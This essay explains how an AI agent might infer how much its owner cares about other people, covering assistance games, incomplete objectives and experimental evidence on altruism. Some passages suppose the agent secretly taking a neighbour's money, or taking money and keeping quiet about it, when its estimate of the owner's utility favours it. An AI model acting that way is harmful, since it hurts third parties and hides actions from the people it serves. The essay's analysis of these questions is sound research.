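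He thinks the Harriet who cares only about her reputation would return it with probability 0.2 if nobody was watching. If she does return it unwatched, his probability that she cares rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82 percent.

Each watched return multiplies the odds that Harriet cares by only 9/8, whereas an unwatched one multiplies them by 4.5, so it takes thirteen watched returns to outweigh a single unwatched one. This assumes the 0.8 is right. If Harriet lives among gossips and the true figure is 0.9, watched returns are no evidence of concern, however many there are.

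This uncertainty wouldn't matter if people always saw what Robbie did, because both Harriets want him to return wallets in public. It matters when he can act without anyone finding out. Suppose he could take money from a neighbour's account undetected. This is worth 6 to Harriet if she cares only about her reputation, and −5 if she cares about the neighbour. After one watched return, taking the money has an expected utility of (8/17) × 6 − (9/17) × 5 = 0.18, so Robbie takes it. After one unwatched return, it has an expected utility of (2/11) × 6 − (9/11) × 5 = −3, so he doesn't.

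Very small caring factors are even harder to detect. Under the Boltzmann rule with β at 1, a factor of one billionth for each stranger, rather than zero, changes the chance that Harriet does a stranger 1,000 units of good by at most one in four million. Robbie could not tell from her behaviour over an ordinary life which of the two factors she has, even though the difference can decide whether strangers get most of a huge fortune or none of it.

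### Teaching the agent

Harriet can deliberately show Robbie that she cares about other people, rather than wait until he happens to see her being kind. In what Russell calls an assistance game, both of them want to satisfy her preferences, but only she knows what they are, and she knows that he is learning from her.

In his simplest example, Harriet makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. Robbie watches, then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Say she values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55. On her own she would make two staples, worth $1.10. But Robbie would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90, worth $49.50 to her. So she makes one of each, worth $1.00, and he makes 50 of each, worth $50. She has given up 10 cents to gain 50. (In equilibrium, she does this whenever she values a paperclip at between 44.6 and 55.4 cents.)

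She could teach Robbie about her concern for strangers in the same way, by taking more trouble over one of them than she otherwise would. If Harriet cared only about her reputation, she would have no reason to fake this concern as long as Robbie kept what he learned to himself, because fooling him would get her an agent that wastes her money on strangers. But if her neighbours can inspect Robbie, she has a reason to fake it, and her demonstrations are no better evidence than watched returns.

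### Concern and envy

Robbie can tell concern from a love of reputation if he sees the right act, but no act would settle some other ambiguities. Suppose that Alice has a caring factor of 0.56 for Bob and an envy term of 0.3. By Russell's formula, her utility is then

U_A = (1 + 0.3) w_A + (0.56 − 0.3) w_B = 1.3 w_A + 0.26 w_B

Dividing by 1.3 gives w_A + 0.2 w_B, which is the utility function of an Alice who cares about Bob with a weight of 0.2 and has no envy. The two Alices would always make the same choices.

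An agent that maximised Alice's utility would not need to tell the two Alices apart, but it would need to if its designer wanted it to ignore her envy. Suppose a plan lowers Alice's wellbeing by 1 unit and raises Bob's by 4. The plan is worth −1 + 0.2 × 4 = −0.2 to the Alice without envy. For the envious Alice, it is worth −1 + 0.56 × 4 = 1.24 once her envy is removed, so Bob gets his 4 units only if the agent knows that she is the Alice it has.

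Suppose Alice envies Bob only when he is ahead of her. Her function is then still 1.3 w_A + 0.26 w_B when she is behind, but it is w_A + 0.56 w_B when she is ahead. By watching her in both positions, Robbie can rule out the Alice with a constant factor of 0.2. He still can't rule out an Alice who gives her own wellbeing a weight of 1.3 and Bob's 0.26, feels no envy, and feels guilt with a weight of 0.3 when she is ahead, because her function matches the envious Alice's in each position.

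*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) tried to separate such motives in real people. In its games, one player chose between two ways of paying both players, and another tried to predict the choice. Many earlier experiments had asked people to divide a fixed sum. In those, giving a dollar away always both helps the recipient and narrows the gap between the players, so concern and a dislike of inequality look alike. Stanley and colleagues instead drew every payoff at random from 1 to 5, which makes 625 possible games, and compared 526 forms of utility function. The form they settled on lets people's sensitivity to a payoff or gap grow faster than its size. This breaks the exact tie between the envious Alice and the guilty one, though Robbie might need to see many choices to notice the difference.

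If the utility function fitted to a person's behaviour has no term for altruism, the fitting procedure attributes their concern for others to a dislike of inequality. An agent using that function would expect Alice to stop caring about Bob as soon as he was as well off as she was.

Another approach is to watch the same person with different people. Suppose Alice keeps passing onions to Bob in a kitchen. She may like passing onions, or she may do it because Bob wants them. If she stops when she works with Carol, who has no use for onions, the second explanation becomes more likely. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) prove that if each agent appears in two sufficiently different groups, an observer can identify exactly how much it cares about others, and can identify what it wants for itself up to a constant. In their simulations,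 the best method estimated altruism with an average error of 0.024, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. When it could observe only one group, its error was 0.352.

In another simulation, an AI partner that could be set to any level of altruism replaced one of three slightly antisocial chefs in a kitchen. When the AI had learned from a method that failed to separate the chefs' motives, raising its altruism did not help its partner and sometimes made things worse, because the AI was acting on a wrong estimate of what the partner wanted.

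The proof assumes that agents know each other's wants and care equally about everyone they work with, but Harriet does neither. If she is kind to her sister and cold to a stranger, an observer who assumes she cares equally about both will misjudge how much she cares about each.

### When people make mistakes

Robbie's inferences so far have also depended on knowing how good Harriet is at getting what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that he knows this. It describes a person by a reward function R, which covers what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns R into actions and includes all the person's biases. Robbie sees only the actions, and many different pairs of R and *p* produce the same actions. If Harriet visits a sick friend every week, she may care about him and plan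 sensibly. She may instead wish him ill and plan so perversely that she always does the opposite of what would serve her ends. Or she may want nothing at all and visit him anyway.

Further observation doesn't help, because all three explanations would still fit even if Robbie could predict everything Harriet would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. The perverse pair (−*p*, −R) differs from the sensible pair (*p*, R) by only two minus signs, so they are about equally simple. The explanation in which she wants nothing is probably simpler than both, because it doesn't have to separate her biases from her aims.

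People nevertheless judge each other's motives constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what people want and what counts as a mistake. An agent would need these assumptions too, and could not get them from observation alone. Russell imagines a frustrated Harriet slapping ten-year-old Alice and immediately regretting it. Robbie should usually attribute the slap to her temper and not conclude that she likes hurting children. But he could also wrongly treat her kindness as the mistake. If he is convinced that she is selfish, he can explain the unwatched wallet as a lapse of attention.

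Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Their mistakes should then come from haste or habit, so a Harriet who reliably defeats her own purposes would be very unlikely. An agent would also give more weight to decisions she thought about for longer, which might count against her concern for others if she is mostly kind on impulse. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea, which they expected to be extremely difficult in practice and criticised for treating human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

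A more recent method estimates a person's preferences and imperfections at the same time. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, allow for players who look only one step ahead, repeat their last move or sometimes act at random. They point out that a player may cooperate out of concern for the other player, in the hope of getting something back, or because they wrongly predict what the other will do. Their players were language models, each instructed to hold one of 24 sets of priorities, in three games about shared resources and risks. A model of a player's behaviour in one game helped somewhat to predict its behaviour in the others. Preferences estimated from 15 standard tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the games. People may well be different, but Robbie should be wary of treating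 Harriet's answers to a questionnaire about her generosity as her caring factors.

### Leaving a term out

Robbie can learn that Harriet has a preference only if he already considers it possible. If he is certain that she values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, and she really values it at 12, he will gradually become sure that she values it at 25. Russell also imagines a Robbie who knows that Harriet cares about sea levels, rainfall and other climate problems, but has never considered that she might care about the colour of the sky. This Robbie will turn the sky orange if doing so would slightly improve the things he knows she cares about.

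In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model what an agent does with an incomplete objective. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The agent's objective includes only some of these attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could have lowered it further to increase an attribute that the objective includes.

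Suppose Harriet and one neighbour have 100 units between them, and her utility is the logarithm of her own units plus half the logarithm of his. Robbie has learned the first term and missed the second, so he keeps moving units to Harriet, down the rows of this table:

| Harriet's units | Neighbour's units | Harriet's true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 5.87 |
| 67 | 33 | 5.95 |
| 80 | 20 | 5.88 |
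| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 |

At first Robbie's mistake benefits Harriet, because she would have wanted some of the neighbour's units anyway. A short trial might therefore persuade her that he understands her well. Once she has just under 81 units, she is no better off than when she started, and after that there is no limit to how much worse off she can become.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any incomplete objective leads to such losses if two conditions hold. First, any change to the world, taken far enough, must become either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold if each extra unit of an attribute matters less than the last. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The second condition would fail if the law guaranteed the neighbour 20 units. Robbie would then have to stop at the third row, and Harriet would be slightly better off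 than at the start. The first condition fails if both her terms are linear and her caring factor is below 1. Leaving the neighbour out of the objective then does her no harm, because an agent with her full utility function would also have taken everything from him.

According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), the referees who accepted the paper had doubts about how far its result carries over to real systems. Real agents may stop long before the last row, but Robbie becomes more likely to reach it as he becomes more capable, and the neighbour is badly off well before that.

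*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares an agent's objective to a contract, since neither covers everything. People fill the gaps in contracts from law and custom. If Harriet sends an assistant out for coffee, she doesn't need to tell him not to push anyone off the pavement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can fill gaps in the same way. This would protect the neighbours even if Harriet had forgotten them, but an agent that followed custom against her considered wishes would no longer be serving only her.

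### Asking first

An agent that knows it could be wrong has a reason to ask. After watching one return, Robbie thought that taking the neighbour's money was worth 0.18 to Harriet and leaving it was worth nothing. If he asks her first, there is an 8 in 17 chance that she approves and gains 6, and otherwise he leaves the money alone. Asking is worth 2.82, so he should ask unless the interruption lowers her utility by more than about 2.65. Russell shows more generally that Robbie does better to let Harriet decide as long as he is unsure what she would decide, she answers correctly and she doesn't mind his asking.

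He has less reason to ask as he becomes more confident. If he were 99 percent sure that she didn't care about the neighbour, acting at once would be worth 5.89 and asking would be worth 5.94, so he shouldn't ask if the interruption lowered her utility by 0.1. This is reasonable if he is right. But if he is confident only because her concern was never among the possibilities he considered, he stops asking in the case where the neighbour most needs him to ask.

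Robbie also chooses what to ask Harriet about. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, study assistants that offer a shortlist and leave the final choice to the user. In one example, Alice picks the best of three routes 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks the second-best by mistake. If the assistant shows her only the best and the worst, she always chooses correctly. An assistant can help her in this way even if its own preferences differ from hers. But if both plans on Robbie's shortlist quietly take money from the neighbour, Harriet's choice between them doesn't protect him, and Robbie can't learn from it whether she cares.

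### Leaving other people alone

Robbie could instead leave everything outside his objective as he found it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain on his incomplete objective would then be a real gain for Harriet. In the table, he would have to stay at 50 units each until he found some new wealth. This protects the neighbour without Robbie having to learn that Harriet cares about the neighbour, but it gives Robbie no reason to help a passerby who has a heart attack. It is also hard to do, since he would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

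Alternatively, Harriet could revise Robbie's objective at regular intervals. This alone is not enough, because in the worst case he could do enormous damage before the first revision, and her safest move would be to switch him off immediately. But if he never wastes resources and his objective always names the things that matter most to her at the time, small enough steps make her better off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if she revises the objective regularly and he also leaves everything else alone, he eventually reaches the outcome she likes best, under some further assumptions about the shape of her utility function.

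This is the second row of the table, where the neighbour has 33 units. He would have kept 50 under the cruder remedy, in which Robbie leaves him alone. The remedy that serves Harriet best is worse for him because she cares about him only half as much as she cares about herself.

### Learning from other people

Robbie could start from what he knows about other people instead of from even odds. If he knew that 80 percent of people care about the owners of lost wallets, a single watched return would make him 82 percent sure that Harriet does. An unwatched return made him equally sure when he started from even odds.

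Aguiar (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, tested whether a person's choices in some areas help predict their choices in another. The same people made choices about risk, time, losses, valuation and sharing with others. He hid one person's choices in one area and had a general-purpose prediction model predict them from that person's other choices and from other participants' answers. The model did better than guessing the typical answer. This advantage disappeared when he shuffled the visible choices between people, so it had depended on information about the individual. Robbie might therefore learn a little about Harriet's generosity from how she buys insurance.

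Language models are another source of priors, since they are trained on a great deal of writing about what people care about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these models may have learned much of what people mean by words like "helpful", which would make it less likely that concern for others is missing from Robbie's list. It seems less certain that the models can predict how strong that concern is. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023), Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol asked chatbots to predict how people in 108 experiments would divide money with a stranger. GPT-4 identified the main types of behaviour but consistently overestimated altruism.

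Newer models vary in how well they predict people's behaviour, and which one is more accurate can depend on the game. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which tests predictions over several rounds of a game, the model HY3 had less than half the average error of Llama3.3-70B when people were dividing money (10.1 against 23.8), but a much larger error when they were contributing to a common fund (42.9 against 26.6). A theory of what people want may help. *General Social Agents* (2025) reports that AI agents whose instructions came from economists' models of social preferences were useful for predicting people's choices in new three-player games that no language model could have seen in training.

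People's own expectations are also an imperfect guide. The players in Stanley and colleagues' games correctly expected others to put themselves first, but they also expected others to dislike being behind more than being ahead. On average, people disliked being ahead more. An agent that adopted the players' expectations would at first overestimate envy and underestimate guilt.

A prior learned from many people pulls Robbie's estimate towards the average person. Until he knows Harriet better, her neighbours therefore benefit if she is unusually selfish and lose out if she is unusually kind. When a person's behaviour reveals little about them, the estimate may depend almost entirely on the prior. The prior should therefore be learned from people like Harriet, since somebody who has arranged to be the only person a powerful agent serves may not be much like the average player in an economics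 experiment.

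## What experiments show about how much people care

Economists and psychologists have spent decades measuring how generous people are on average. Their simplest test is the dictator game. An experimenter gives one person, the dictator, a sum such as $10 and asks how much of it to pass to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. A dictator who cared only about their own money would pass nothing.

In *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) pooled the results of more than a hundred such experiments. On average, dictators gave about 28 percent of the money. Just over a third gave nothing, about one in six gave exactly half, and one in twenty gave everything. They gave more when the recipient was plainly in need, and older people gave more than students. Dictators also gave more when they knew something about the recipient. When Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy told dictators the recipient's surname, the average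 gift rose from 18 to 27 percent. When Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators identify the recipients and hear a little about them, the average gift reached 52 percent.

Inferring a caring factor directly from these gifts gives the wrong answer, because people seem to treat the money they are dividing as though it were everything the two of them owned. Suppose Alice and Bob are students with similar incomes, and Alice has $10 to divide between them. A dollar matters about as much to him as to her, so this is the linear case again, and she should keep all $10 if her factor for him is below 1. Yet many people give $3. If Alice treats the $10 as all the money they have, and values money logarithmically for both of them, a gift of 28 percent implies a factor of 0.28/0.72, or 0.39.

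### Changing the price of a gift

An agent can't infer from one gift what Alice would give on other terms. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and a stranger on eight different sets of terms, or eleven in the last session. In one decision, a student had 60 tokens, each worth one point if kept and two if passed on. In another, a token was worth three points to the student and one to the stranger. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters paid out one decision chosen at random. Across the decisions, giving the stranger a dollar cost the student between 25 cents and $4.

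Andreoni and Miller wanted to know whether any utility function could have produced each student's choices. Suppose Alice picks split A when she could have had split B. If she later picks B when she could have had A with money to spare, no utility function that rises with money can fit both choices. The "GARP" of the title, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, rules out such reversals, including indirect ones that involve several other splits. Of the 176 students, 158 never broke this axiom or either of two related ones. For most of the other 18, a tiny change to one choice would have fixed the problem, and only three were seriously inconsistent. The test was reasonably hard to pass by luck, since people choosing at random would have failed 78 percent of the time with eight decisions and 95 percent with eleven.

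This experiment directly tests whether a utility function can include altruism, as the containment argument requires. The students treated giving much like buying an ordinary good such as coffee, and gave less when giving cost them more. But the utility functions cover only what two players gained in one session, and neither player could gain more than $16.

The students wanted very different things. Some kept every token, some gave both players the same payoff, and some gave each token to whoever would get more money for it.

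| Type | Fits exactly | Fits roughly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 22.7% | 24.4% | 47.2% |
| Equalising | 14.2% | 16.2% | 30.4% |
| Total-maximising | 6.2% | 16.2% | 22.4% |

An exact total-maximiser has a caring factor of 1. An exact equaliser has no single factor, because he will pay any price to bring the stranger level with him but nothing to put the stranger ahead. The perfectly selfish students may not have a factor of zero. They kept everything even when giving up a dollar would have given the stranger $3, so they valued the stranger's dollar at less than a third of their own, but any factor below a third would have produced the same choices.

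For the students who fitted only roughly, Andreoni and Miller estimated a formula with two parameters. Writing *s* for the share of weight on oneself,

U_A = (*s* x_A^ρ + (1 − *s*) x_B^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If Alice has this function, another dollar for Bob is worth

((1 − *s*)/*s*) × (x_A/x_B)^(1−ρ)

of her own dollars. When they have equal amounts, this is simply (1 − *s*)/*s*, which comes to 0.32 for the roughly selfish students, 0.53 for the rough equalisers and 0.74 for the rough total-maximisers. It rises if Bob is poorer. For the roughly selfish group ρ was 0.62, so if Bob had a tenth as much as Alice, his next dollar would be worth 0.76 of hers. Even "selfish" people may care quite a lot about someone much worse off. The formula also implies that Alice gives away the same fraction of any sum, however large, as she does when both her terms are logarithmic, but sums of up to $16 can't show whether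 that is true of a fortune.

More recent estimates are similar or lower. In Stanley and colleagues' games, choosers who cared positively about both players put about three-quarters of the weight on themselves, again a factor of about 0.32. But this average covers only 30 people and excludes the third of choosers whose estimated altruism was negative. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) analyses the choices of 136 people, mostly students at Tilburg University, in 18 short games of trust, cooperation and bargaining. On average, they put a weight of about 0.16 on the other player's money when they were ahead, and about −0.15 when they were behind. They also put a weight of 0.25 on doing what would be right if everybody did it, which is the κ in Alger and Weibull's formula. Some of what looks like concern for Bob may therefore come from following this principle, not from caring about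 him.

### Friends, acquaintances and strangers

Harriet presumably cares more about her sister than about the hundredth person in her address book. In 2006 the psychologists Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin published a way to measure the difference, in *Social Discounting*. In the usual version, people imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, in order. They then make a series of choices, such as $75 for person number 20 or $65 for themselves, and $75 for number 20 or $55 for themselves. The point at which they switch shows how much they would give up for that person. Jones and Rachlin found that the amount, *v*, falls with a person's rank, N, along a hyperbola:

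*v* = V / (1 + *k*N)

V is the amount someone would give up for a person at zero distance, and *k* measures how quickly their generosity fades with distance. *What Makes You Generous?* reports a good fit to the same curve in China, with *k* at 0.044 for people who grew up in the countryside and 0.074 for those who grew up in cities. If V is $75 and *k* is 0.05, Alice would give up about $71 for the person closest to her, $37.50 for the 20th closest and $12.50 for the 100th. Dividing these amounts by the $75 each person receives gives caring factors of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.17.

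A hyperbola falls steeply at first and then very slowly. If Alice's list included all eight billion people, the last of them would have a factor of 2.5 billionths, but everyone's factors would add up to about 396. If all her terms were logarithmic, she would keep only one part in 397 of what her agent produced, and about 89 percent would go to people outside her closest 150. This is a wild extrapolation from a list of 100, and nobody can rank eight billion people, but it shows how much the result depends on the part of the curve that the experiments never reach.

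Researchers have repeated the finding many times, including in one preregistered direct replication. But in *Generalizability is not optional*, Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019) reviewed the comparable studies and found that 40 of the 43 groups of participants were American, university students or both. They ran an adapted version of the experiment with 40 American students, 200 villagers in Bangladesh and 44 people in a rural settlement in Indonesia, for stakes of up to a day's wage. Only the Americans gave less as social distance increased, though the Bangladeshis and Indonesians gave less to people who were better off than themselves. If Harriet came from one of those villages, an agent that started from the American curve would wrongly expect her to favour her closest friends.

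The same experiment makes it harder to rely on Andreoni and Miller's finding that people give consistently. Among participants who gave anything, 80 percent of the Bangladeshis and all of the Indonesians switched back and forth at least once, refusing to make a cheap gift to someone and then agreeing to a more expensive one. Tiokhin and colleagues checked for misunderstanding and did not think it explained their results. Andreoni and Miller's participants, who were economics students with calculators, may have been unusually consistent.

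People's concern also depends on what is at stake. *Social discounting of pain* describes choices between pain for oneself and pain for someone else. Participants accepted more severe pain to spare the closest person milder pain, so their factor for that person was above 1. They gave number 5's pain the same weight as their own. By number 45 they slightly favoured themselves, choosing pain for the other person 57 percent of the time. With *k* at 0.05, the money curve gives number 45 a factor of about 0.31. An agent that had learned how Harriet shares her money could therefore badly underestimate how much she minds other people's pain.

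Group membership also matters. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* found that the odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times higher when the other player belonged to the chooser's own group. At that ratio, if 40 percent of people were generous to an outsider, about 75 percent would be generous to an insider. In most of the countries, more generous participants distinguished more sharply between insiders and outsiders. A 25-nation study by psychologists at the University of Cologne, published in November 2025, found that people also value others' outcomes more when they see the others' culture as similar to their own.

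However, people don't always favour those closer to them, so Harriet won't necessarily care more about her neighbours than about strangers. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* reanalyses games with 18,411 people from 42 societies. Just under half cooperated more with their compatriots than with foreigners and strangers, but 32 percent did the opposite.

### Taking, not knowing and not being seen

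In the standard dictator game, the least generous choice is to keep all the money. In 2007 the economist John List also let some dictators take money from the recipient. About 70 percent of his dictators gave something in the standard game. When they could also take a dollar, only about a third did, and when they could take everything the recipient had, about one in ten did. Nicholas Bardsley reported a similar effect in 2008. Engel's pooled results had shown no significant effect of such an option, but Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann rechecked them in 2014 and found that it clearly reduces giving. This was the only important finding of Engel's that did not hold up.

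No caring factor of any size can explain this. If Alice would rather give Bob $1 than keep everything, she should still prefer that when she can also steal from him, because both options are still available. Like Sen's dinner guest with the last apple, she is responding to what else she could choose. Perhaps giving nothing seems mean when every alternative is kinder, but restrained when she could have stolen from him. Her choices could pass Andreoni and Miller's test, in which nobody could take anything, and still be a poor guide for Robbie because he can nearly always take something.

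People also give less if they can avoid finding out how their choice affects the other person. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, dictators chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for the stranger, and $5 each. About three-quarters chose the equal split. Other dictators saw only their own payoffs but could reveal the stranger's for free. Many didn't look, and when the $6 option did leave the stranger with only $1, just 38 percent chose the equal split.

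In *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (2025), Catherine Molho and colleagues repeated this kind of test with 7,978 people. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Guilt makes us more prosocial* (2025), 60 percent made the generous choice when they knew the consequences, and 41 percent did when they could avoid knowing. The gap was larger among people prone to guilt. In *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* (2025), Yamamoto and Hashimoto tried to arouse more empathy among 200 Japanese adults by making it possible for players to lose money. This changed neither how often people were generous nor how often they avoided the information.

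Robbie usually knows the consequences, so he has to decide what to do for someone who would rather not know them. If Harriet cares about the stranger but tends to avoid finding out how her choices affect him, her informed preference is for the equal split, and Robbie should choose it. If she only wants to avoid guilt, he would serve her better by taking the $6 and keeping quiet about it. Both Harriets behave the same way until somebody tells them the truth. Even then, both might choose the equal split, one for the stranger's sake and the other to avoid feeling guilty.

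Whether secrecy reduces giving depends on who would otherwise be watching. Andreoni and Miller mention two experiments in which even the experimenter could not tell who had given what, and the average gifts were 9 and 15 percent. In their own experiment, students gave 23 percent when giving a dollar cost them a dollar. But in the 20-country study, telling people that their choices would be shown online to all the participants made almost no difference. In *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, a briefing on the study, Molho points out that these observers were anonymous strangers, and that people might care much more about being seen by someone who could affect their reputation. A professor running the experiment could well be such a person.

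### Paying to make others poorer

In 2001 Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald let players pay to "burn" one another's winnings. Destroying a dollar cost between a few cents and 25 cents, and most players destroyed some of the others' money. Anyone who pays 25 cents to burn a dollar has a factor of −0.25 or lower for the dollar's owner, at least at that moment. The burners mainly targeted rich players, and many seemed to consider whether a player deserved the money, since the experimenters had given some players arbitrary advantages. The burners may therefore have been punishing what they saw as unfairness.

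Andreoni and Miller looked for spite without any of this background. They gave 34 students fixed numbers of points for themselves and a stranger, and let each student decide how much a point was worth to both of them, from nothing to 10 cents. When the student had 20 points and the stranger had 110, cutting the value by a cent would cost the student 20 cents and the stranger $1.10, so students would do it only if their factor for the stranger was below about −0.18. Eight of the 34 did it, lowering the value to 6.4 cents on average. When the students had more points than the stranger, they rarely cut the value, and usually only by a cent or two. Only one student ever reduced it to zero. This looks more like envy than malice, and it would seldom hurt people poorer than Harriet.

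The results of Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh are harder to explain by envy. In their 2009 "joy of destruction" game, two players each received money and could destroy the other's, but gained nothing from it. When the victims could not retaliate, players destroyed money in almost 40 percent of decisions. Pride might explain some of this, since destroying Bob's money leaves Alice ahead of him. Many of these people would presumably have left the other player's money alone if they had feared retaliation, and the owner of a powerful agent has little reason to fear it.

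Spiteful behaviour is more common in some places than others. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran the same game with students in 15 countries. Players could contribute to a common fund and then pay to punish one another, and some paid to punish the people who had contributed most. This was most common where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak. So far, researchers have checked findings on spite far less extensively worldwide than those on generosity and wilful ignorance.

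### Larger sums and larger samples

Most of these experiments involve small sums, about the price of a lunch. *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* reports an experiment in which 516 people chose how much of a possible lottery prize to promise to charity before they knew whether they had won. The prize was 5, 100 or 1,000 euros. People promised a smaller fraction of larger prizes, and hardly anyone gave away all of a larger prize, although giving everything is the most common choice in ordinary charity experiments. But the number of people giving half hardly changed, and when the prize was 1,000 euros, a month's pay for people of the participants' age, the average gift was still about 20 percent.

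*Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* reports an even bigger test. Two wealthy donors gave 200 people in seven countries, from Kenya to Canada, $10,000 each to spend almost as they liked. On average, the recipients spent more than $6,400 to benefit others, including nearly $1,700 on donations to charity. If the terms in their utility functions were all logarithmic, spending 64 percent on others and keeping 36 percent would imply factors adding up to about 1.8, with the 17 percent given to charity accounting for about 0.5 of that. However, the recipients may have felt that they ought to pass some of the money on because it was a gift from a stranger.

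The largest experiment concerns people the participants will never meet. In *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (2025), Andre, Boneva and colleagues offered people a choice between $100 and $70. If someone and a randomly matched compatriot both chose the $70, a climate charity would receive $400. The full results, in *Homo cooperans* (2026), cover 101,123 people in 125 countries, and 69 percent worldwide chose the $70. In the earlier analysis, which used about half of these people, the proportion ranged from 28 percent in Egypt to 92 percent in the most cooperative countries.

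Somebody who expects 47 percent of others to cooperate pays $30 for an average donation of $188. This makes sense if a dollar for the charity is worth at least 16 cents to them, or at least 9 cents if they expect 80 percent to cooperate. But the experimenters planned to pay only one in ten people in one of 114 countries, so the $30 had about a 1 in 1,140 chance of being real. In the other 11 countries, the choice was hypothetical. People's answers can also change when the money is imaginary. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) found that hypothetical gifts clustered around an equal split more than real ones did.

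People expected 47 percent of their compatriots to cooperate, according to the University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate* (2026). In 124 of the 125 countries, they underestimated how many would. In Germany, people expected 48 percent to cooperate, and 86 percent did. An agent that learned about human nature by asking people what others are like would at first underestimate Harriet, at least in choices of this kind.

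### From games to caring factors

The factors in this table assume that people treat the money in the experiment as all there is.

| Towards whom | Rough caring factor, for money |
|---|---|
| The closest friend or relative | 0.9 to 1 |
| The twentieth-closest person | About 0.5 |
| An anonymous stranger | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| An anonymous stranger, when even the experimenter can't see | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| A stranger who is ahead | About −0.15 |

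These figures are averages, and many people are far from them. A quarter to a third of players give a stranger nothing, and one student in sixteen valued a stranger's money exactly as much as their own. The first two rows come mainly from studies of students and Americans. *Gender differences in dictator giving* cites evidence that people who give more in the game also tend to donate more to charity and return money more often, so the game does measure something about the people who play it. But that doesn't show that the factor itself carries over to other decisions.

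If the factor measured in a dictator game applied to every stranger, people would behave very differently outside the laboratory. Suppose Harriet earns $50,000 a year, her utility is logarithmic in each person's income, and her factor for every stranger is 0.2. She should then give money to anyone with less than $10,000 a year. Billions of people have less than that, so she would keep giving until she had only about five times as much as the poorest people on Earth. Hardly anyone does this, including people who give away a fifth of the money in a dictator game. In the game, they decide how much to share with one stranger, using money they didn't earn. Their factor for that stranger may be 0.2 while their factor for each of the other eight billion is close to zero, or their sympathy may not add up from one person to the next. A decision about a whole society affects all of those people at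 once, and uses wealth that Harriet already thinks of as hers.

It is hard to say how far to lower the estimate. If Harriet's terms were all logarithmic, an agent would give strangers almost everything even if the weight on each were only a thousandth of 0.2. If her terms were linear, it would give them nothing even at the full 0.2. The agent can't learn from the games which kind of terms she has, because none of the games has involved enough money to show whether she would ever have enough. Games about money also don't show how she would weigh a famine or a war. If the pain experiments are any guide, she might care far more about strangers' suffering than about how much money they have.

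## What giving and the conduct of powerful people show

Outside the laboratory, people decide every year how much of their own money to give away, and a few decide how to treat a whole country. Their records also provide evidence about who Harriet is likely to be, which the games do not. She could be a person chosen at random, but a powerful agent would more probably belong to someone who founded or financed the company that built it. It could also end up with someone who seized it.

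### Ordinary households

Americans give about 1.7 percent of their disposable income to charity, down from peaks of 2.4 percent in 2000 and 2005 (Uchida, 2026, *Key takeaways from Giving USA on 2025 philanthropy trends*). Most of the money stays in the country. Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) puts gifts to international affairs at $33 billion, or about 5 percent of the total from individuals, bequests, foundations and companies. If individuals divide their gifts in the same way, a Harriet with $50,000 of disposable income gives away $850 a year, about $45 of it to work abroad. Some of the $152 billion given to religious organisations probably went abroad too. Charity Times' *World’s wealthiest continue to be less generous* reports that fewer than one in five donations in Britain go to global charities.

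Taken at face value, these sums imply much less concern for others than the dictator games do. If Harriet's utility is logarithmic in everyone's income and she could easily send money to somebody living on $1,000 a year, then giving no more than $45 implies a factor of at most 1,000/50,000, or 0.02, which is a tenth of a typical laboratory estimate.

People in richer countries give a smaller share of their income. Charities Aid Foundation's *World Giving Report reveals factors that increase generosity to good causes* (2026) covers 105 countries and includes money given for religious reasons or directly to someone in need. People gave an average of 1 percent of their income, with 1.6 percent in Africa and 0.6 percent in Europe. Civil Society's *UK drops to 75th most generous country in CAF rankings* (2026) lists Nigeria at 2.8 percent and the UK at 0.7 percent. The previous edition (Charities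 Aid Foundation, 2025) found 1.45 percent in low-income countries and 0.7 percent in high-income ones.

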